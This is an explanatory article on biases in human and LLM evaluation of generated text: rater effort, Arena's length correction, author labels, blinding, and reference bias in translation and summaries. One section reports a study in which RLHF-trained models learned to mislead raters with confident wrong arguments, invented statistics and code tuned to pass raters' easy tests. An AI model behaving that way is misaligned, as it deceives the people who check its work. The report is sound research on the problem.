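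The workers could have done little fact-checking, although the instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for examining two texts, and typical earnings came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in both texts. In the earlier experiment, raters had agreed almost perfectly on refusals, which are obvious at a glance (0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but their agreement on factual errors was only 0.64.

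Overall quality scores also correlated with how assertive a text was (0.68), though the correlation doesn't establish whether tone raised the scores or whether good answers also strike people as confident. Asking workers to look for errors before giving an overall score made their scores track the errors more closely than those of workers who weren't asked to look.

### Taking length and layout out of a ranking

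A public leaderboard can't make its visitors check facts, but it can measure some of the surface features that sway them. Arena does this as it does for position, by adding a term for each feature to the Bradley-Terry model. For length, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + b × x)/400))

Here x is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. It is 0 for answers of equal length and approaches 1 as A's answer becomes much longer than B's. The number b measures how many rating points length is worth.

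Suppose A's answers are typically 300 words long and B's 100, so that x is 0.5, and A wins 64% of the votes. Without the correction, A leads by 100 points. If the estimate of b from all the votes is 80, then length explains 0.5 × 80 = 40 of those points. The corrected lead is 60, so A should win about 59% of votes when the two answers are equally long.

The fit can separate length from ability because length varies from one vote to the next. If A wins 59% of votes when the answers are equally long and 64% when its answer is three times as long, b captures the difference. If A's answers were always three times as long as B's, a lead of 60 points plus 40 for length would fit the votes between them just as well as a lead of 100 points with no length effect. Distinguishing the two explanations would require votes on other pairs of systems.

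Chatbot Arena introduced this correction in August 2024 under the name "style control". It adjusted for length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and length had the largest effect. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. GPT-4o mini had previously ranked above several much more capable models, which many users found hard to believe.

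The correction can remove real quality along with the bias. Suppose system A writes a longer answer whenever a rusty pan can be saved, because it explains how to scrub and oil the pan, and visitors prefer those answers for the instructions. The model accounts for length but not for the instructions, so it attributes these wins to length and lowers A's score.

Votes can be corrected only for surface features that someone has measured. A computer can easily count words and headings, but people or another model must score assertiveness, which misled Hosking's raters about the facts. If the correction removes a model's advantage from long answers, its developer could still gain votes by giving it a more confident tone.

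An experiment that changed only the style of an answer would separate the two effects better than any formula. But changing style alone is hard. In Hosking and colleagues' study, telling models to sound cautious also made their answers shorter and raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

### Training a model on what raters approve

If raters reward features that have little to do with accuracy, a system trained on their judgements can learn to produce them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is then trained to write answers the reward model scores highly.

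Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this. Among answers rated equal in quality, those from Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than those from Cohere's models, which learned from human preferences by a simpler method. But the models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers to compare the same model before and after training. In the reading task, the model was given a long passage and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

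Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one on earlier raters' verdicts on this kind of argument and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, there weren't enough human judgements to learn from, so they watched how their raters worked. The raters typically tried each program on two or three simple test cases, and the researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

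Then 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Training signal | Change in approval | Raters' wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
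|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming: two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after the training, although the share of correct answers had barely changed. In the first row, raters did worse than a coin toss. The figures there also imply that they rejected more correct answers than before, about 5 in every 100 answers, so the training seems to have made both right and wrong answers harder for raters to recognize.

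Raters' comments and the texts suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, for example by starting with one option and ending with the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and sometimes included invented statistics. The coding model learned to write programs that passed raters' simple tests. Its programs also became harder to read, so raters relied even more on those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made its mistake easy for raters to find.

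Wen and colleagues checked other explanations for why raters did worse after the models were trained. Raters used the full three minutes for the reading answers both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they hadn't become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of raters did worse, depending on the task, so a few gullible people weren't responsible either. When the researchers trained the models on correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers and misled raters much less often, which points to the human-like reward as the cause.

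The study is still weaker evidence about ordinary evaluations than its title suggests. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, but the raters had only three minutes. Even before the training, they were wrong over 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so little time to check the passage, they had to rely on the argument. The reading model may not have seen all of a typical passage either, because it was a version of Llama 2, which in its standard form handles about 4,000 tokens at once. If it couldn't look up the answer, it could raise its score only by arguing better.

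The study's design partly produced the programming result, because the reward was only for passing easy tests. Wen and colleagues defend this choice by showing that the reward correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). With only ten raters, the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant. All the models were small, and the researchers did not test whether raters with more time or more skill would have been fooled as often.

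The 2025 translation contest showed a similar effect with automatic judges. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs, but placed considerably lower with the human raters. Kocmi and colleagues think this is probably because its developers had used similar automatic scores to train it. The gap was widest for Egyptian Arabic, where it had the best automatic score but the human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. The raters could catch this because the system had been trained to score well with software. If a system is trained to win people's approval, more votes of the same kind will miss the problem, and finding it takes a separate check of whether the answers are right.

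### Raters who use an LLM

A rater with little time can also have an LLM do the reading. Reiter warns that some paid workers do this, and there is some evidence for it. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired a few dozen online workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46% of them had used an LLM. The share among raters could be lower, because an LLM saves less effort on a simple vote than on writing a summary, but far more people use LLMs now than when the study was done.

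Older ways of catching careless workers don't help much when workers can use LLMs. Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6% of participants for explanations that were copied, vague or inconsistent with their answers, but an LLM can supply a clear and relevant explanation for any verdict.

Raters can use a model's help without making their ratings worse, if the researchers plan for it. In some of Riley and colleagues' tests, translators started from error marks made by an LLM. They deleted over a quarter of these and added enough of their own to mark about as many errors as translators who had started without any marks. Their marks also agreed slightly better with those of translators who had done a second reading. Starting from the LLM's marks saved little time, 12% for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German.

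People vary widely in how critically they treat such suggestions. Riley and colleagues planted false errors, each marked as major, among the real errors another translator had marked. On average, the translators left 13% of the planted errors unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, though one translator left 79%. These were professionals who mark translations regularly, and Riley and colleagues caution that less experienced raters might behave differently.

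Raters who secretly use an LLM do the most harm when researchers are collecting votes to check an LLM judge. Suppose the judge agrees with people's own votes 70% of the time and with LLM-written votes 95% of the time. If a third of the raters submit an LLM's votes as their own, the judge will appear to agree with people about 78% of the time. The researchers would then overstate how well the judge matches people, and the raters might well appear to agree more with one another too.

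## How the expectations of researchers and raters change the scores

The manager of the kitchenware shop chose system A and wants it to win. That wish can affect the votes even if every rater reads carefully. Psychologists distinguish three ways that expectations distort a study.

In the observer-expectancy effect, the researcher's expectation changes the result. A manager who expects A to win might introduce A's answers more warmly than B's, or decide that an unclear vote was probably meant for A. Rater expectation is what the rater believes beforehand. A rater who thinks newer chatbots are better may favour A if told it is newer, even if the manager is neutral. Demand characteristics are features of a study that lead raters to guess its purpose and adjust their answers. If only A's answers begin with the shop's slogan, a rater may conclude that the shop wants A to win and vote for it out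 of politeness, despite preferring B.

The three can work together. The manager's hope shapes the instructions, and raters infer from them which result the manager wants and vote for it. But the three need different remedies. Hiding the systems' names keeps raters' beliefs about those names from affecting their votes. It doesn't stop the manager from misreading a vote, or stop the slogan from influencing raters who can still see it.

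### Clever Hans and the maze rats

The best-known case of the observer-expectancy effect is Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer, but right less than one time in ten when they didn't. Questioners unknowingly helped Hans by growing tense as the taps neared the right number and relaxing when he reached it, and he had learned to stop when they relaxed.

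In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode reported an experiment in which students trained ordinary rats to run a maze. They told some students their rats came from a bright strain and others that theirs came from a dull one, and the supposedly bright rats did better. Another of Rosenthal's experiments is closer to text evaluation because it measured ratings. Experimenters showed people portraits and asked them how successful the person in each one looked. The experimenters who had been led to expect high ratings collected higher ones.

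Other psychologists doubted that the effect was as strong or as common as Rosenthal believed. Barber and Silver argued in 1968 that many of the experiments hadn't shown it convincingly.

Most of the evidence about researchers' expectations comes from psychology and medicine, and very little from text evaluation. The closest example is a 2012 experiment by Dell and colleagues on interactive computer systems, cited in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* (Schoch, Yang and Ji, 2020). Participants who knew which system the interviewer had developed tended to say they preferred it, even when it was worse. This kind of demand characteristic requires an interviewer in the room. Online raters don't see the researcher, so they miss some of these cues, but the researcher's expectations can still affect the scores through the instructions, the choice of items and the handling of doubtful votes.

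To test whether expectations change votes on text, researchers could tell half of the people who run the sessions that A is better and the other half that B is, give all the raters the same texts, and compare the votes.

### Researchers who rate their own systems

Some researchers rate outputs for their own papers. They know the hypothesis, and they have usually read hundreds of their system's outputs, so they may recognise its style even with the names removed. The problem is milder with colleagues from the same laboratory, who may not know the system's style but often know whose project it is.

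A team can at least avoid having people judge texts they made themselves. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues, 2023) compared three agency translations of news articles with a fourth that two translation scholars had carefully written for the project. One of the scholars was also an author of the paper, so the team hired 11 other people to rate the translations. The team still wrote the instructions and analysed the scores, and its expectations could have influenced either step.

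### Leading questions and chosen examples

Schoch and colleagues argue that the wording of a question can decide a result. In each of their three invented examples, a researcher who built system A compares it with an older system B.

In the first, the researcher asks, "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" A neutral question would be how the two compare in fluency. The leading version suggests that A is more fluent, and even a rater immune to suggestion would have no natural way to answer that B is.

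The second example is about demand characteristics. System A rewrites sentences in a formal style and always ends them with a full stop. The researcher tells raters that sentences ending in a full stop count as more formal than those ending in an exclamation mark, without noticing the connection to System A's output. Raters can now tell what the researcher wants, and Schoch and colleagues point out that paid workers have an extra reason to comply.

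In the third case, the instructions include sample formal sentences. The researcher has been reading A's output for months and picks samples that resemble it. Raters then use those samples as their standard, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Schoch and colleagues make this argument in an opinion paper, and they didn't test it by showing different wordings to different raters. The psychology they cite also isn't closely related to text evaluation. The classic framing experiments, for example, showed that people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses, which is not much like judging fluency.

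Schoch and colleagues sampled 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that included a human evaluation, only eight gave the actual questions. Readers of the other 43 can't check whether the wording was leading. Schoch and colleagues advise readers to be sceptical of those evaluations, which is sensible, although the unreported questions may have been neutral.

Gehrmann and colleagues also warn that researchers may build questions around what they already know a model does well or badly. If they know that model A is chatty and model B is terse, asking which answer is friendlier makes A almost certain to win, even if the question is worded neutrally.

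*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) tested how the wording of a question affects LLM judges. It found that some model families tended to agree with whatever statement the question contained, while others tended to reject it. Human raters may follow neither pattern. This would be easy to test by randomly assigning raters one of two versions of a question.

Telling raters that all the texts come from a machine may lower the standard they apply, even if the notice is meant to be fair. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), raters scored synopses, half of them written by people and half by AI. When raters knew the true author of each, the AI synopses lost points for readability and attractiveness, while the human ones stayed about level. When raters were told that every synopsis was AI-written, the pattern shifted in the AI's favour. The researchers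 suspect that these raters were pleasantly surprised.

### Choosing between labelled texts

The evidence is much better for raters' expectations than for researchers', because researchers can easily show people the same text under different labels. If the scores change, the label must have caused the change.

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used a book by the French writer Raymond Queneau that tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite the story in 30 of the same styles. Then 556 people each compared five pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the style. One group saw no labels, and its instructions never mentioned AI. A second group saw true labels, and a third saw the labels swapped.

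*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) used the same three conditions with online workers, who cast 16,200 votes on rewritten encyclopedia paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive writing. The table shows how often raters chose the AI's text in each study. Haverals and Martin also gave their task to 13 LLM judges.

| Texts and raters | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
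|---|---|---|---|
| Literary styles, people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Literary styles, LLM judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| Rewritten paragraphs, people | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| News summaries, people | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasive writing, people | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

In every row, the AI's text did worst when raters knew that an AI had written it and best when they thought a person had. Zhu's raters slightly preferred the AI's text when they saw no labels, but a researcher who showed them only true labels would have concluded that people prefer human writing by nearly two to one.

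Haverals and Martin measure the bias as the difference between swapped and true labels (the last two columns), which is 13.7 points for people. This is the effect of switching both labels at once. Compared with no labels, true labels lowered the AI's score by 7.5 points and swapped labels raised it by 6.2. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the same difference between swapped and true labels was 32 to 37 points.

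The two studies differ in so many ways that the reason for the gap is unclear. Zhu and colleagues paid 42 to 60 cents for a task that typically took three or four minutes, and a rater in a hurry could choose by the label without reading. Demand characteristics may also have contributed. When one text is labeled "Human Generated" and the other "AI Generated", a rater can easily guess what the study is about, and some may give the answer they think the researchers expect.

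The literary experiment has a different weakness. The human label named Queneau and his translator, while the AI label named GPT-4, so some people may have been deferring to a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels and got a similar bias, but only with LLM judges.

### Scoring one labelled text

Experiments in which each person sees one text with one label usually find smaller effects. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had people read one of two very short stories by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with a label crediting a human author, a label crediting Claude, or no label. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 254 people in the analysis gave the stories an average of 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was statistically significant.

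The label did change how long readers thought the story had taken to write. They typically guessed 148 minutes for the human author and six for Claude. Readers who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more, which fits a theory that readers value effort. But readers who enjoyed the story may have assumed it had taken longer.

Todasco and Cesare's result doesn't rule out an effect of labels. The margin of error on the 0.20-point gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.44, so the study could easily have missed a modest penalty. Another 43 people, whom the analysis left out, couldn't correctly recall the label they had seen a few minutes earlier, and a label can't bias raters who don't notice it.

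Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran the largest set of experiments, 16 on creative writing with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling people that AI had written or helped to write a text lowered its scores by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a news page from Berg's business school. Giving the AI a name and personality or presenting it as a person's tool did not reliably shrink this penalty. Prize-winning stories by people also scored lower when they were labelled as AI work. Results varied between experiments. In one with 2,755 people, the label lowered enjoyment but had no significant effect on scores for creativity or quality.

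Todasco and Cesare's gap of 0.20 points is a drop of about 4%, so their null result and this 6.2% are compatible.

A small change in ratings can also produce a large change in votes. Suppose two texts are equally good on average, and the gap between one rater's scores for them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If a text scores 0.20 points higher when labeled human than when labeled AI, the AI's text will win 42% of votes with true labels and 58% with swapped ones. This swing of 16 percentage points is close to what Haverals and Martin found.

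### When the label matters less, or more

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labeled it as written by an expert AI or a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 points out of 100. The effect was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference well within the margin of error. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the argument was. However, both labels described the author as an expert, and a plainer AI label might have made the argument less persuasive.

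The effect of an AI label on news falls somewhere between its effects on fiction and on policy arguments. Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies and found that the label slightly reduced the credibility of articles, and reduced it more when a person had written them. Todasco and Cesare used only AI-written stories, and Gallegos and colleagues used only AI-written arguments, so experiments like theirs may understate the label's effect on human writing.

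*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that labels affected the scores only of comments with flawed logic. The study asked 505 people to rate the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. Each person saw the same one of five labels on every comment. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. The flawed ones scored as follows.

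| Label on the flawed comments | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

The human label raised scores by almost a full point compared with no label, while the AI label didn't lower them. People who saw either of the top two labels also spent about three minutes less on the task, perhaps because they trusted the writer and relaxed. Labelling text as human-written could therefore hide the faults an evaluation is meant to find. The size of the effect is surprising, because readers would normally assume that a person wrote an unlabelled news comment. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

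### How the label compares with the text

Whether a label matters in practice depends on how much the texts themselves differ. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, measured the effects of both the label and the text in the same study. They took 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each participant read one answer, with a true or false label, and rated its empathy from 1 to 5.

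| | Label says physician | Label says chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's answers scored 1.02 points higher than the physicians', averaged over both labels. Labeling an answer as a physician's raised its score by 0.30 points, averaged over both kinds of answer. The text's effect was more than three times as large as the label's, and ChatGPT's answers would have scored higher under any labels. In a contest as close as those in Haverals and Martin's study, a label effect of the same size could have changed which side won.

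The effect of the label is less certain than the effect of the text. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept the 1,454 who passed their checks, which included correctly naming the author on the label. Of those, 978 had seen the physician label and 476 had seen the chatbot label. If the two groups started out the same size, the checks removed about 62% of the chatbot group and 21% of the physician group, so the people left in the two groups may differ in how seriously they take a label.

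*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites nine studies of emotional support by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants, in which people found identical AI replies more supportive when they thought a human had written them.

All of these experiments compare a human label with an AI label, but most text evaluations compare two AI systems. In those, a dislike of AI should lower both scores and largely cancel out. The experiments make it plausible that labels such as "new" and "old", or the names of two companies, also affect scores, but they don't measure by how much.

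Labels also sway LLM judges. In the literary experiment, they swayed the LLMs by 34.3 points, two and a half times as much as they swayed people. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, also found that LLM judges preferred answers with a human label, and that they mentioned the label in at most 2% of their explanations. But labels barely affected the three newer models that Nahar and colleagues tested, perhaps because checking an argument for fallacies depends less on taste.

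### How to blind a study

The shop already hides the systems' names from its raters, which is called single blinding. A double-blind version of its study could work like this:

1. A colleague who takes no further part gives each answer a random code, removes names and slogans, and keeps the list that matches codes to systems.
2. As before, software randomly chooses the answer on the left. If A were always there, a rater who identified it once would know it from then on.
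3. The instructions don't name the systems or say that one of them is new.
4. Someone who has seen only the codes runs the sessions and answers the raters' questions.
5. Before the votes come in, the manager writes down which votes to exclude and how to count ties.
6. Someone analyses the results under the codes, and only then does the colleague open the list.

The first three steps make the study single-blind, and the fourth makes it double-blind. The last two guard against researchers seeing the result they hope for in the data. Without them, a manager who knows that A is behind could find good reasons to exclude a few careless raters who preferred B.

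Ruben and colleagues followed much of this procedure in a second part of their study. Eleven research assistants scored the medical answers for features such as reassurance and medical jargon. They didn't know who had written the answers or what the study was for. Nobody mentioned AI in their training, so they had no reason to look for signs of a chatbot. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues asked the group that saw no labels to guess which text was human before choosing the better one, so even those raters were thinking about authorship.

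### Where blinding fails

A text still shows its writer's habits after the name is removed. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on telling AI content from human content, includes many in which people did little better than chance. In one, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. But the five frequent ChatGPT users studied by Russell and colleagues were almost never wrong, so blinding may fail with the experienced raters researchers would like to hire.

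Raters comparing two chatbots also have an easier task than those lecturers, because they only need to notice a difference between the two, such as one always ending with a question, and don't need to know what AI writing looks like in general. After 20 items, most of them probably will notice. Recognising a style does no harm by itself, but it lets raters carry an opinion from one item to the next, and those who know the system from elsewhere can identify it.

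In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), raters tended to prefer human writing when they could clearly identify it and machine writing when they couldn't. One Russian rater who identified every news text correctly preferred the human ones, while two less accurate raters preferred the machine ones. This could be the label effect, with raters' own guesses taking the place of the label. Or people who notice the habits of machine writing may simply dislike them, which would be a legitimate judgement of the text.

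Raters who can't identify the source often guess. When Gallegos and colleagues named no author, 39% of people thought a person had written the argument, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. These guesses can affect scores just as a label can. In an experiment in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, people found replies with a human label less empathetic the more they suspected that AI had edited them.

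Researchers can ask raters afterwards which system they thought was the new one. If 30 raters guess at random, there is only about a 5% chance that 20 or more will be right, so that result suggests that the blinding failed. But raters may be guessing from the quality of the answers. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. If the shop's raters assume that the better answer comes from the new system, and A is both new and better, they will guess correctly without recognising anything. Asking before they vote would avoid this but would make them think about the source. It's safer to ask a separate group who don't vote.

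Researchers can hide a system's typical formatting by putting every text into the same format, as Hwang and colleagues did, but then raters no longer judge what the system produced. If the original layout helps readers, removing it makes the text worse. A team could show the original format to half the raters and the common format to the other half. If the ranking changes, the team still has to decide whether the layout revealed the source or improved the text.

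A blind vote may also overstate how well the shop's customers will receive the chatbot's answers, because they will be told that they are talking to a chatbot. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, until they believed that an AI had written them. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) compared readers' opinions before and after they learned that AI was involved, and found that trust and liking fell most for personal messages. The shop should therefore hide the source when it tests which chatbot writes better answers, but show the label that customers will see when it tests how they will react to the chatbot on its website.

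## Reference texts and other cues shown beside the answer

Besides an author's name, a rater may see a model answer, a rival text, a list of citations or another rater's score next to the text being judged. To test whether any of these affects the verdict, researchers can keep the text the same, change only what appears with it, and check whether the score changes, as in the experiments with swapped author labels.

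A cue that changes a score can make it more accurate. Suppose the kitchenware shop shows 30 people only system A's answer, and shows 30 others the same answer next to a cook's model answer. The second group will probably give A's answer a lower, more accurate score, because the cook's answer reveals that A is wrong about throwing away rusty pans. The test shows that the cue affects scores, but the researchers still have to work out whether it led raters towards the right score or away from it.

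### Why raters see a reference

References are most common in translation, where they let people judge a text without knowing the source language. Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, write that using references lets far more people take part, makes the work quicker and easier, and removes differences in how well raters read the source. If online workers see both the source and a reference, some will probably ignore the source, which makes their scores inconsistent.

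Raters may treat the reference as the standard. Suppose the cook's reference answer recommends scrubbing off rust with steel wool, and a chatbot recommends coarse salt and half a potato, a common household method. A rater who knows nothing about cast iron may mark the chatbot down because its advice differs from the cook's. This is called reference bias, and it can also raise the score of a poor text that resembles the reference.

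### One hundred translations and four references

*Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) applied the fixed-text test to machine translations of Chinese news. Four teams of professional translators had each produced a reference for every sentence. From 919 sentences, Fomicheva and Specia picked 100 whose machine translation was much closer to some references than to others. This makes any effect of the reference easier to find, but the effect may be smaller on ordinary sentences.

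Twenty native English speakers, all translators or researchers in related fields, judged the 100 machine translations. They formed four groups of five, and each group saw a different human translation as the reference. They rated how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Another five raters, who could read Chinese, compared the translations with the source.

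The four groups judged the same texts, but their average scores were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. Agreement between two raters, measured by average kappa, was 0.163 when they had different references, 0.197 when they had the same reference and 0.190 when they saw the source. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases raters.

One example is the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you," which is clumsy English but close to the Chinese.

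| Reference the raters saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| "But all this is beyond your control." | 3.4 |
| "However, you cannot choose yourself." | 2.0 |
| "However, not everything is up to you to decide." | 2.0 |
| "But you can't choose that." | 2.8 |

The machine translation's score was highest when the reference used nearly the same words. But the references also differ in meaning. The third reference implies that you can decide some things, while the machine translation means that you can decide none. A rater who follows the instructions and compares the two meanings should take off points. The machine translation then loses points unfairly because of the reference and the question, not because the rater is misled by unfamiliar wording.

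The group averages also don't fit the idea that raters rewarded shared words. The group with the highest average (2.74) had the reference with the least word overlap (BLEU 0.106). The group with the lowest average had a reference with one of the two highest BLEU scores (0.165).

### The errors in the first analysis

Ma and colleagues checked the published code and found several mistakes in the margins of error for kappa. Fomicheva and Specia seem to have used the bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random samples of the data to see how much it varies. Each sample should be as large as the original data, and the same item can be drawn more than once. The code drew only 20 pairs of raters per sample, out of 40 pairs who shared a reference and 150 who didn't, and never drew the same pair twice in a sample. It took 50 samples instead of the usual thousand or so, and it labelled a much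 narrower range as the one containing 99% of the results.

With these mistakes corrected, the ranges for the two average kappas overlap, so the difference of 0.034 is poor evidence of bias. But the overlap doesn't rule out bias, because two 95% ranges can overlap even when the difference between the averages is statistically significant.

Ma and colleagues also compared the kappas of individual pairs of raters. The kappas differed significantly in 13% of comparisons between a pair who shared a reference and a pair who didn't, and in 12% of comparisons between two pairs of the same type. These comparisons couldn't have revealed much, because a kappa from one pair and 100 items has a margin of error of about 0.13, nearly four times the difference in question.

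Ma and colleagues' remaining objection was that ordinary differences between people could explain the whole 0.76-point gap between the highest and lowest groups' average scores. In one group, the five raters' personal averages spanned 0.97 points, even though all five had seen the same reference.

But this compares individuals with averages of five people, and averages vary less. Across the four groups, the raters' personal averages spanned about 0.77 points. If differences between people were the only cause, the four group averages should typically span about 0.3 points, and should span 0.76 only about once in a hundred studies. The reference therefore probably did affect the scores. However, Fomicheva and Specia don't report assigning raters to groups at random, so one group may just have been stricter.

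Showing a reference can change average scores without changing how the systems rank. If it lowers every system's score by half a point, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if the reference lowers one system's score more than another's, and neither paper measured that.

### Comparing each translation with its own correction

Ma and colleagues then ran a new experiment in which they hired professional translators to correct each machine translation. The translators saw the source but no reference, and didn't know the study's purpose. A corrected version differs from the machine's only where the machine was wrong, so a rater who compares the two has no reason to penalise an unusual but correct phrase.

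Online workers scored each machine translation against a corrected version of it and, in a separate run, against an ordinary reference. Each average included scores from at least 15 workers. If similarity to the comparison text affects scores, a good translation with unusual wording should score well against its correction and badly against the ordinary reference.

The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for 100 Chinese-to-English translations and 0.854 for 70 English-to-Spanish ones. BLEU, calculated with the ordinary references, correlated with the scores from the first run at only 0.399 and 0.588. Ma and colleagues concluded that there was no significant evidence of reference bias.

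One translation in each set was an exception to the pattern, scoring well against its correction but badly against the reference. In the Chinese set, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish set, the source was "A straightforward man". The machine translated "straightforward" as *sencillo* (simple, unaffected), while the reference used *sincero* (sincere). Ma and colleagues accept both translations, but raters who saw only the Spanish thought the machine's version was an error. Two cases in 170 aren't evidence of a widespread problem, but they show that a reference can lower a good translation's score.

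The experiment could easily have missed a modest bias. Ma and colleagues standardised the scores, which removes differences in overall level, and such differences don't affect a correlation anyway. If the ordinary references had lowered every score equally, the result would have been the same.

A correlation of 0.885 is also compatible with bias that affects some translations more than others. Even if the scores against the corrected versions measured quality perfectly, the scores against the references could contain errors about half as large as the real differences in quality and still correlate at 0.885. Some of that error would be ordinary noise, but we can't tell how much because the paper doesn't report how closely two runs with the same reference would have matched on these texts.

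A more sensitive check would subtract one score from the other for each translation and test whether the difference grows with similarity to the reference. Ma and colleagues had the data for this check but didn't report the result. Their experiment makes a bias as strong as BLEU's very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a bias of a few points, which could decide a comparison between two good systems.

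### A machine that matched a translator

At the 2019 WMT contest, the best German-to-English system appeared to be as good as a human translator. Raters had scored both against a reference, a second human translation. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) found that the machine's wording was much closer to the reference than the human translator's was, with BLEU scores of 35.9 and 21.9 out of 100. This gave the machine an advantage if raters favored translations that resembled the reference.

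Toral had three people rank translations of 317 sentences against the German source, without treating either human translation as the standard. Excluding ties, the two professional translators among them preferred one human translation to the machine translation in 325 of 544 votes (60%). They also preferred it to the other human translation, which had served as the reference. Toral concludes that reference bias probably contributed to the original result.

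But Toral also changed the raters and let them see more of the surrounding text. The third rater, who was not a translator, also worked without a reference, and preferred the machine's version to the human one by 66% to 19%. Toral also overturned a claim that a machine had matched a translator from English to Russian, even though the original raters hadn't used a reference. More skilled raters and more context may therefore explain much of the German result.

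### Summaries judged with and without a reference

Raters of summaries can read the original article without knowing a foreign language. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had online workers score summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 under three conditions. In the first, workers saw the article and judged how well the summary covered it. In the second, they saw a reference summary and judged how similar the two summaries were in content. In the third, they saw neither and rated how much they liked the summary.

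Across 12 systems, the average scores when raters saw the article and when they saw the reference had a correlation of −0.247. Twelve systems are too few to distinguish this from zero, but two measures of the same quality should correlate strongly. A second round included GPT-3 and the reference summaries.

| Writer of the summary | Neither shown | Article shown | Reference shown |
|---|---|---|---|
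| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 |
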